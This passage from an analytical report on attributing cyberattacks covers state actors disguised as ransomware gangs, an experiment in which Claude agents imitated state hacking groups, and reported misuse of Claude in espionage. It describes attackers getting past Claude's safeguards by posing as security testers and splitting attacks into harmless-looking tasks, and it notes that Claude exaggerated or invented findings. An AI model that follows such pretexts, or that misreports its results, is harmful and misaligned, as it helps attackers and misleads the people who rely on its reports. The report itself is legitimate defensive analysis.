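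Both programs had the same weakness as disguises. A real extortionist needs to be able to restore the files, because victims will stop paying if nobody gets anything back, and an analyst can check whether the program allows it. A state that wants to steal data can pose as a ransomware gang more easily, because those gangs steal data too.

On Yom Kippur, 2 October 2025, attackers broke into Shamir Medical Center, a large government hospital in Israel. The ransomware gang Qilin claimed responsibility. Apostol's *Shamir Medical Center in Israel Targeted by Qilin Ransomware Gang* reports that the attackers demanded $700,000 and claimed to have stolen about 8 terabytes of data.

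This looked like Qilin's normal business. CTech noted that the gang wasn't typically linked to any state, and quoted Gil Messing of Check Point as saying it had listed 500 victims that year. But some people suspected Iran early on, as shown by the Ynet headline *Shamir Medical Center hit by suspect Iranian cyberattack, key systems disrupted*. On 22 October, Israel's National Cyber Directorate said Iran was behind the attack, according to Iran International's *Israel says Iran behind cyberattack on hospital* (2025).

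Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) later reached a similar view, describing the attackers as probably Iranian operators who had joined Qilin's affiliate programme. If so, the Qilin label was partly true, because the attackers had the gang's permission to use its brand, and perhaps its software, even if the gang didn't know who they were. Check Point thinks the arrangement gave the attackers practical help as well as cover, since Israeli hospitals had probably strengthened their security after earlier attacks.

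The exposure took only 20 days, but investigators had an unusually obvious suspect. Check Point describes a campaign by Iran's intelligence ministry and Hezbollah against Israeli hospitals that goes back to late 2023. A company outside Israel that received the same ransom demand might never have suspected Iran.

### MuddyWater and the Chaos gang

MuddyWater, which works for Iran's intelligence ministry, had used ransomware as cover before. The Hacker News lists a campaign against Israeli organisations in 2020 and destructive attacks that Microsoft disclosed in 2023. It also links the group to the hospital attack, although Check Point blames Iranian operators without naming MuddyWater.

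Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes the early 2026 intrusion that the company also attributes to MuddyWater. This time the attackers appeared to be affiliates of Chaos, a gang that had claimed 36 victims by late March and usually steals a victim's files before encrypting them. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens, type their passwords into text files, and add the attackers' devices to their employer's login checks. The attackers then installed remote-support programs and a backdoor, copied data, and emailed several employees to open ransom negotiations.

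A matching entry appeared on Chaos's leak site, where the gang threatens to publish stolen data. The entry hid the victim's name until a countdown ended. A second email told staff to look on their desktops for a note with access details for a private chat. Rapid7 searched every machine and found no such note. The attackers eventually published the data, which the victim confirmed was genuine, but they seem never to have encrypted any files.

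Rapid7 took the missing encryption and the missing note as signs that money wasn't the main aim. Neither is strong evidence by itself, because some criminals extort victims over stolen data alone and others are disorganised. Rapid7 also says that security software could spot and stop the backdoor, so the intruders might have lost access before they could encrypt anything.

The connection to Iran came from other evidence. The intruders' first program was signed with the code-signing certificate mentioned earlier, which was in the name "Donald Gay". The program received commands from a web domain that researchers had also linked to MuddyWater earlier in the year. Rapid7 counted the Teams conversations as another similarity, but they fit Chaos nearly as well as they fit MuddyWater, because Rapid7's own profile of the gang describes affiliates who impersonate IT support staff and talk victims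 into granting remote access.

The certificate also calls for caution, because Check Point found certificates in the same name on CastleLoader, a program that criminals rent, and suggested that MuddyWater and the criminals might have used the same supplier. But Check Point's list supports Rapid7's argument. The CastleLoader certificates in it have different serial numbers from the one in the Chaos case, which appears on only two files, both copies of StageComp, a downloader that Check Point classes as MuddyWater's malware.

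But one of those two files is the program that Rapid7 found in the Chaos intrusion, so the certificate and the malware are not independent clues. The attribution depends heavily on how well other companies had already connected StageComp to MuddyWater. Rapid7 claims only "moderate confidence", which seems about right.

Rapid7 calls the intrusion "sophisticated" but thinks an inexperienced programmer probably wrote the backdoor. The programmer had disguised some suspicious parts of the code and left equally suspicious ones in plain view. An investigator who judged the attackers by the backdoor would have put them in a fairly low tier of skill, and the ransom demand would have seemed to confirm that judgment.

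Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders who see what looks like ransomware may at first treat the attack as a crime for profit, which can slow attribution and complicate the response. A victim preoccupied with the negotiations and the leak may not look for the remote-support programs that would let the intruders return.

Rapid7 suggests that MuddyWater may have switched to the Chaos brand because Israel had exposed the Qilin operation. If that guess about motive is right, exposing a disguise can lead the attacker to choose another.

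### A prankster with a state's name

A disguise can also make an attacker look more important than they are. In September 2026, the security company K7 Labs investigated a computer that displayed a Pakistani flag, a ransom note and the words "pakistanware by APT36". APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, is a Pakistani espionage group that usually goes after military and diplomatic targets.

According to IntelFusions' *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (2026), the earliest event K7 could find in the incident was someone running a piracy tool for activating Microsoft software. A cryptocurrency miner arrived next, followed by two remote-support tools and finally the fake ransomware, with 12 to 24 hours between stages. The fake ransomware encrypted nothing, and its ransom note gave no amount, deadline or way to pay.

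K7 found the evidence for APT36's involvement inconclusive. It saw no data theft and no sign that anybody had targeted a particular organisation, and it thought the incident looked more like a hoax or a minor prank. It also argued that espionage groups don't usually announce themselves with flags. State hackers do sometimes like theatrical touches. Sandworm allegedly wrote destructive malware that could draw a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot* on its victims' screens, but the mask didn't point to the Russian army. Attackers can put any name they like on their malware, so the name is almost worthless as evidence of who they are.

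### Disguising identity and disguising tier

An Olympic official who believed the forged header would have blamed the wrong country but still prepared for a state attacker. Lazarus and Sandworm both work for governments, and a serious operation by either would normally belong in RAND's OC4, so the forgery would have made little difference to the level of security the official chose. It could have done diplomatic damage, and Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky warned that wrong attributions could have severe consequences.

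A ransomware disguise can instead lead the victim to underestimate the attacker, even if no innocent country is accused. The victim may conclude that an OC3 gang broke in and that SL3 protection will keep the next one out. An AI company whose weights were stolen this way might pay the ransom and consider the matter closed, while an intelligence service kept a copy of the weights.

The table compares the cases. The last column gives the time from the attack, or from the malware's first appearance, to the first dated public statement described above.

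| Case | Apparent attacker | Later conclusion | Apparent tier | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Lazarus | Sandworm | About right | Forgery: four weeks; criminal charges: 32 months |
| WhisperGate, 2022 | Ransomware criminals | A group sponsored by the GRU | Too low | Fake ransomware: two days; attacker: 17 months |
| Shamir Medical Center, 2025 | Qilin affiliate | Iranian operators | Too low | 20 days |
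| Chaos case, 2026 | Chaos affiliate | Probably MuddyWater | Too low | A few months |
| "APT36" malware, 2026 | Pakistani state group | Unknown, perhaps a prankster | Too high | Attacker still unnamed |

Posing as a criminal gang also takes much less work than posing as another state's hackers. Sandworm allegedly spent months studying Lazarus's malware to imitate it, and still made a mistake. A state can look like a gang by writing a ransom note or becoming an affiliate. An affiliate gets the gang's real brand, leak site and negotiating methods, so there may be nothing fake for an analyst to find. If the affiliate also encrypts the files and restores them when the victim pays, even the inconsistencies that Microsoft and Rapid7 noticed will disappear.

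### How often deception works

These cases might suggest that false flags usually fail, which is plausible. A forger has to make every part of the operation fit the false story, while an investigator needs to find only one contradiction. Olympic Destroyer's header didn't fit its code, WhisperGate's ransom demand didn't fit its destructive design, and the Chaos intruders promised a note that wasn't there. Attackers also reuse certificates and domains because replacing everything for each operation is expensive. The longer investigators look, the more likely they are to find such clues.

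But these are only the disguises that failed. Suppose investigators have exposed eight state operations that posed as ransomware. If half of such disguises fail, there were 16 operations. If one in ten fails, there were 80, and 72 of them are still recorded as ordinary crimes. Investigators can't tell from the eight known cases which failure rate is right. The Record mentions that groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran have all adopted such methods, so the number of attempts may not be small.

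The exposed cases also drew far more attention than most attacks do. Researchers around the world examined the Olympic malware. WhisperGate struck Ukrainian government agencies while Russian troops were massing on the border, and an attack on an Israeli hospital was bound to interest Israel's intelligence services. A private company that quietly hires a consultant to deal with a ransom demand will get a much less thorough investigation. It may ask the consultant only to restore the systems and find out what the thieves took.

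A false flag also doesn't have to last for ever. WhisperGate's ransom note fooled Microsoft for two days at most, but the program had already done its damage by then. The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer gained at least four weeks of confusion, during which competent researchers publicly blamed three different countries. If they mainly wanted to prevent a quick and unanimous accusation against Russia, they succeeded, even though Kaspersky found the forgery. AI tools may make this kind of imitation easier, which would make even short-lived disguises more attractive.

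Investigators can make the opposite mistake and see deception everywhere. Once they know that a Rich header can be forged, they can dismiss any inconvenient header as a forgery. Kaspersky avoided this by testing the header against the code and finding a specific contradiction. Symantec also avoided assuming deception in the RA World case, where it suspected an employee's sideline rather than a cover for espionage. The Sandworm indictment accuses one officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, of a similar sideline, sending deceptive emails to car dealers and cryptocurrency exchanges, apparently for his own profit. An investigator who traced those emails to the GRU could have mistaken them for a state operation.

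The most useful checks for a victim are fairly simple. IntelFusions advises comparing any ransomware screen with the actual state of the files before calling a negotiator. Rapid7 recommends investigating the whole intrusion, not just the extortion, including how the attackers got in and which remote-access programs they left behind. An intruder who demands money but has also set up a way to return unnoticed may have a motive other than money, or may be a gang that plans to extort the same victim twice.

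Undetected disguises also distort the statistics that investigators use. The earlier example had forty criminal intrusions and ten by states, or odds of 4:1. Whoever classified them presumably mistook any state operation convincingly disguised as ransomware for a criminal one. If three of the forty were state operations, the correct numbers were 37 and 13, and the odds were a little under 3:1. The correction would be larger for victims that states particularly want to rob, which probably include developers of advanced AI models.

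## Whether AI agents make attackers look alike

Cobalt Strike gave unrelated attackers the same tool, but they still had to decide how to use it. An AI agent can take over many of those decisions. It is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. If an intelligence officer and a petty criminal use the same model to carry out intrusions, it may search the same folders in the same order for both. Investigators would then be unable to use some of the habits they trust most to tell attackers apart.

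Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Russian and Chinese hackers who use the same AI to write an attack script. The script is then less useful for telling them apart. Either side could also ask the AI to imitate a third group, which would make false flags easier.

AI could also make a small team look large. If agents do most of the work, a ten-person OC3 operation might produce as much activity as a hundred-person OC4 operation.

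*Synthetic APTs*, the June 2026 paper that announced the collapse of attribution by TTPs, claims to have found both that AI agents look alike and that they can imitate a particular group. Evidence for one of these findings can count against the other. If every agent behaves the same way, investigators can't tell who is using one, but the agent isn't a convincing copy of a group like Lazarus either.

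### One model in five roles

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds AI agents for hacking and defence, led the experiment. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. It played five state groups: APT28, APT29, APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus. For each role, the researchers wrote several pages of instructions based on MITRE's profile of the group. The instructions for Sandworm mentioned the false flags in Olympic Destroyer. A person then gave the agent a starting machine, some network addresses and a goal, and left it to work alone.

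The agents attacked two practice networks. The enterprise network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and an intruder could move around it fairly easily. The military network imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. Another AI agent defended each network and had 30 minutes to prepare. In half the runs the defender was also Opus 4.6, and in the other half it was a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. Five roles, two networks and two defenders made 20 runs of about six hours each.

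The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The last column gives the share of techniques seen on the enterprise network that also appear in MITRE's profile of the assigned group.

| Role | Enterprise, Opus defender | Enterprise, small defender | Military, Opus / small defender | Match with own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 / 0 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 / 0 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
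| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 / 0 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Sandworm | 2 | 10 | 0 / 2 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

The researchers counted all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or draws. The network clearly mattered much more than the role, but the difference between the networks is less sharp than it appears from these counts. The researchers defined a compromise as control of the central accounts system or at least three machines, and a successful defence as one that left the attacker with at most one machine. Sandworm took two machines in one run on each network, yet they counted the enterprise run as a win for the attacker and the military run as a marginal win for the defender, whose session had ended before the break-in.

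The attackers might eventually have taken over the military network too. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the enterprise network and about 48 for the military one. The researchers say the attackers on the military network had run out of promising routes well before the six hours ended, but a real intruder could come back the following week with a stolen password.

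All five roles began by scanning for machines, listing the services on them and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines, and turned it into a command-and-control channel, which is not in any of the five groups' profiles. The researchers argue that a defender watching the early stages could not have told the roles apart, and that real attackers will also behave alike if they use the same agents.

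### How good were the imitations?

The 80% match means that 33 of the 41 techniques the agent used also appear in APT29's profile, not that the agent looked 80% like APT29. The researchers compared each role only with its own group, so their figures don't show how many of the 41 would also have matched APT28 or Lazarus.

Many intruders would probably have matched the groups in the paper. The lists for all five groups share at least a dozen techniques, including logging in with valid accounts, searching files for passwords and running commands through PowerShell, a scripting program that comes with Windows. An intruder who used only those techniques would match all five groups perfectly.

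The published percentages don't show how many of the 41 techniques also appear in APT28's profile. If 31 did, the run would match APT28 at 76%, and an analyst would have little reason to prefer APT29. If only 12 did, the match would be 29%, and the agent would have produced a fairly distinctive imitation.

Some later habits that the researchers consider specific to one role also appeared in other roles' runs. They attribute the use of stolen passwords in scrambled form to APT28, but their results also record it in runs by APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus. APT29's way of copying the accounts database also turned up in a Sandworm run. This overlap supports their claim that the agents behaved alike but undermines their claim that the agents impersonated particular groups. They write in the abstract that the agents could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups, but in the discussion that the agents'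 traces bear "little resemblance" to the assigned profiles.

The similarity also has other possible explanations. Every agent started from the same machine, with a list of addresses and no stolen password for the target. A human tester in that position would probably scan and guess as well. The Velociraptor program had a preset password, so taking it over was an obvious move for anyone who found it. To learn how much of the similarity came from the model, the researchers would have needed comparison runs with people, with other models, and with Claude given no group to imitate. They acknowledge using only one attacking model and almost entirely the same agent software. In a preliminary test with different software, the APT28 and APT29 roles again matched their own profiles at 55% to 80%.

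The experiment also didn't test attribution, although its title is about it. Opus 4.6 wrote the reports on the attacks and labelled the techniques, and a person checked its work against the logs, but nobody tried to identify the attacker from the evidence. A better test would give experienced analysts the logs without the role names, mixed with logs from human intrusions, and ask them who was responsible. It would also need some criminal roles, because all five groups in the experiment work for states, and even a perfect imitation would have shown only that an agent can disguise which state is attacking.

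Analysts might have quickly rejected these imitations. The agents brought no custom malware, didn't encrypt their command-and-control traffic and made little effort to remove their traces. The agent imitating APT29 was told to be extremely stealthy over months or years, but in one run its password guessing alerted the Opus defender after two hours. The agents left almost none of the kinds of evidence that investigators used to attribute the SolarWinds attack. The researchers list most of these gaps themselves. Their company builds such agents and benefits if readers find them impressive.

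There is better evidence that an agent can carry out a long intrusion after a single message from a person, at least on a poorly segmented network with default passwords. This matters for judging an attacker's tier of sophistication, regardless of whom the agent imitates.

### A state campaign that needed little human work

Anthropic had already reported a real case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

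The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

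The hackers relied mostly on open-source security-testing programs. Most of what they developed themselves was software to connect those programs to Claude. A victim who judged the attackers by their tools would have put them in a low tier, but somebody who could see all 30 targets would probably have assumed they were a large team.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, each could accomplish five to ten times as much. Ten people could then look like 50 to 100, up to the size of RAND's OC4 team. The real gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Extra labour also can't give a criminal gang the state support that OC4 includes.

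Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its full report didn't explain why. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted this and reported that the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as hashes and addresses that other defenders could search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism, and a consultant quoted by The Stack said the report lacked even an "attribution hint".

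The critics were right that outsiders couldn't check the attribution, though this doesn't make it wrong. Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf. That is a reasonable complaint about the word "sophisticated", which Anthropic used freely, but many state groups already used ordinary tools. This operation was new in how little of the work people had to do.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic later gave CyberScoop some reasons for naming China. The operation's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with known groups, its targets were consistent with China, and the hackers' use of Claude followed a pattern of working hours and holidays. Working hours had pointed to the wrong country in the SolarWinds case. Holidays are somewhat better evidence because fewer countries share them, but a patient attacker can imitate a holiday schedule too.

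### Individuals working on a state's scale

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, draws the much broader conclusion that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In Anthropic's view, the main difference between criminals and states is now what they want.

In one case, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Such rewriting quickly makes file hashes useless for identifying the malware. It could also weaken comparisons of malware code, which Rani and colleagues rated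 among the hardest kinds of evidence to fake.

Another attacker was a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got inside at least 14 of them. The hacktivist used Claude to help develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, which worked on at least four sites. An investigator who saw dozens of targets and an attack on an undocumented flaw would probably not have suspected that one person was responsible.

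A third group, of Chinese speakers, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province. One of the group's automated processes found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in a month. These are not comparable with the $500,000 Chrome flaw in RAND's example, because they were in other products and many may not have been usable. But if students with an AI model can find even a few working flaws this way, the use of a zero-day in an attack does much less to rule out lower-tier attackers.

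The students may have been closer to the state than the word "undergraduates" suggests, though. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group also collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, and Anthropic describes the whole operation as espionage.

A Russian-speaking criminal actor who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies used stolen access to AI models to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude, and every attempt to get it failed. The Chinese campaign of 2025 had also targeted about 30 organisations, so the number of targets wouldn't have distinguished the two campaigns.

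The earlier example of fifty intrusions shows how quickly this kind of evidence can lose its value. Suppose that, before AI agents, six of the ten state intrusions and two of the forty criminal ones belonged to campaigns against dozens of targets. An intrusion from such a campaign would have been three times as likely to come from a state as from a criminal. If agents raise those numbers to eight and twenty, it would be two and a half times as likely to come from a criminal as from a state. The numbers are invented, but such a reversal wouldn't require states to become any less capable.

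Anthropic's cases are not a representative sample, because the company chose the most notable ones. It also has a commercial interest in its models being seen as powerful. Its accounts emphasise speed and volume, but they also show that attackers still differ in other ways. The Russian operation broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers. One of the criminals, by contrast, exposed their own server's address and sold stolen card details from a website named after the French police.

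AI agents most obviously help with new tools and knowledge of the target, two of the four qualities used earlier to compare Volt Typhoon with a gang. They seem to have helped less with this criminal's discipline. An investigator can therefore still learn something from an attacker's care and choice of targets, even if the amount of activity no longer shows how many people are involved.

### What an AI provider can see

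Attackers who use a commercial AI model also create a new kind of evidence, because the company that runs the model can see their accounts and requests. Lohn pointed out that AI companies could monitor these requests, block some of them and keep records for later investigations.

Anthropic learned from such records what two of the Hunan operators were studying and where one was applying for work. The victims would have struggled to learn that from a suspicious login. A provider can also see one attacker preparing to attack several organisations, which an individual victim usually can't.

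But the name on an account may be that of another victim. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the attack traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. A provider that looked only at the account would have blamed the wrong organisation.

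Attackers can also put false clues in the instructions they give an AI agent. The hackers in the 2025 case posed as security testers to get Claude's help. An attacker who expects the provider to read everything could also write in another country's language or mention a false employer. For now, many attackers seem careless about what their instructions reveal, but that may change as providers publish more of what they find.

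Attackers can avoid the provider by running a model themselves. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found China-linked hackers had installed open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into. No commercial provider can monitor those models. The owner of the cloud network might find the model and its records, but only after noticing the break-in.

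This limits how far Anthropic's conclusion about states and individuals applies. The most careful state teams have good reason to use private models, and the money to do so. If they do, a commercial provider will see mainly the less careful state operations, and the gap between states and individuals will look narrower in its records than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only the use of Claude.

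Outsiders also have to trust the provider's interpretation of records they can't inspect. Anthropic partly answered the criticism of its 2025 report by publishing indicators of compromise for several of the 2026 cases, including network addresses the attackers had used. Other defenders can use these to check whether they have seen the same activity, but not to check the conversations from which Anthropic inferred who the attackers were.

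Other evidence survives even if an agent carries out the whole attack. Lohn mentions the attacker's motive, the location and ownership of the infrastructure, and communications between the people in charge. He also expects AI to help investigators combine clues from more sources, which could speed up attribution. Infrastructure may become less informative, since the Russian operator had already automated registering web addresses and setting up servers. The choice of target still helps identify the attacker when few people would want the stolen information, as with the designs of Ukrainian drones, but it helps less when the target is an AI model, because criminals want access to those too. Some people also try to copy models through large numbers of ordinary accounts, without breaking in.

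The AI company that found an intruder using an engineer's password can first check how fast the intruder worked. If the intruder performed several operations a second for hours, that would suggest an agent, and the company could then infer little about the size of the team from the number of machines reached. The company can also give the times and details of the intrusion to the main AI providers, who can search for matching requests. If it sells access to its own models, it should search its own records too, since the intruder may have stolen a customer's key and used one of those models in the attack.
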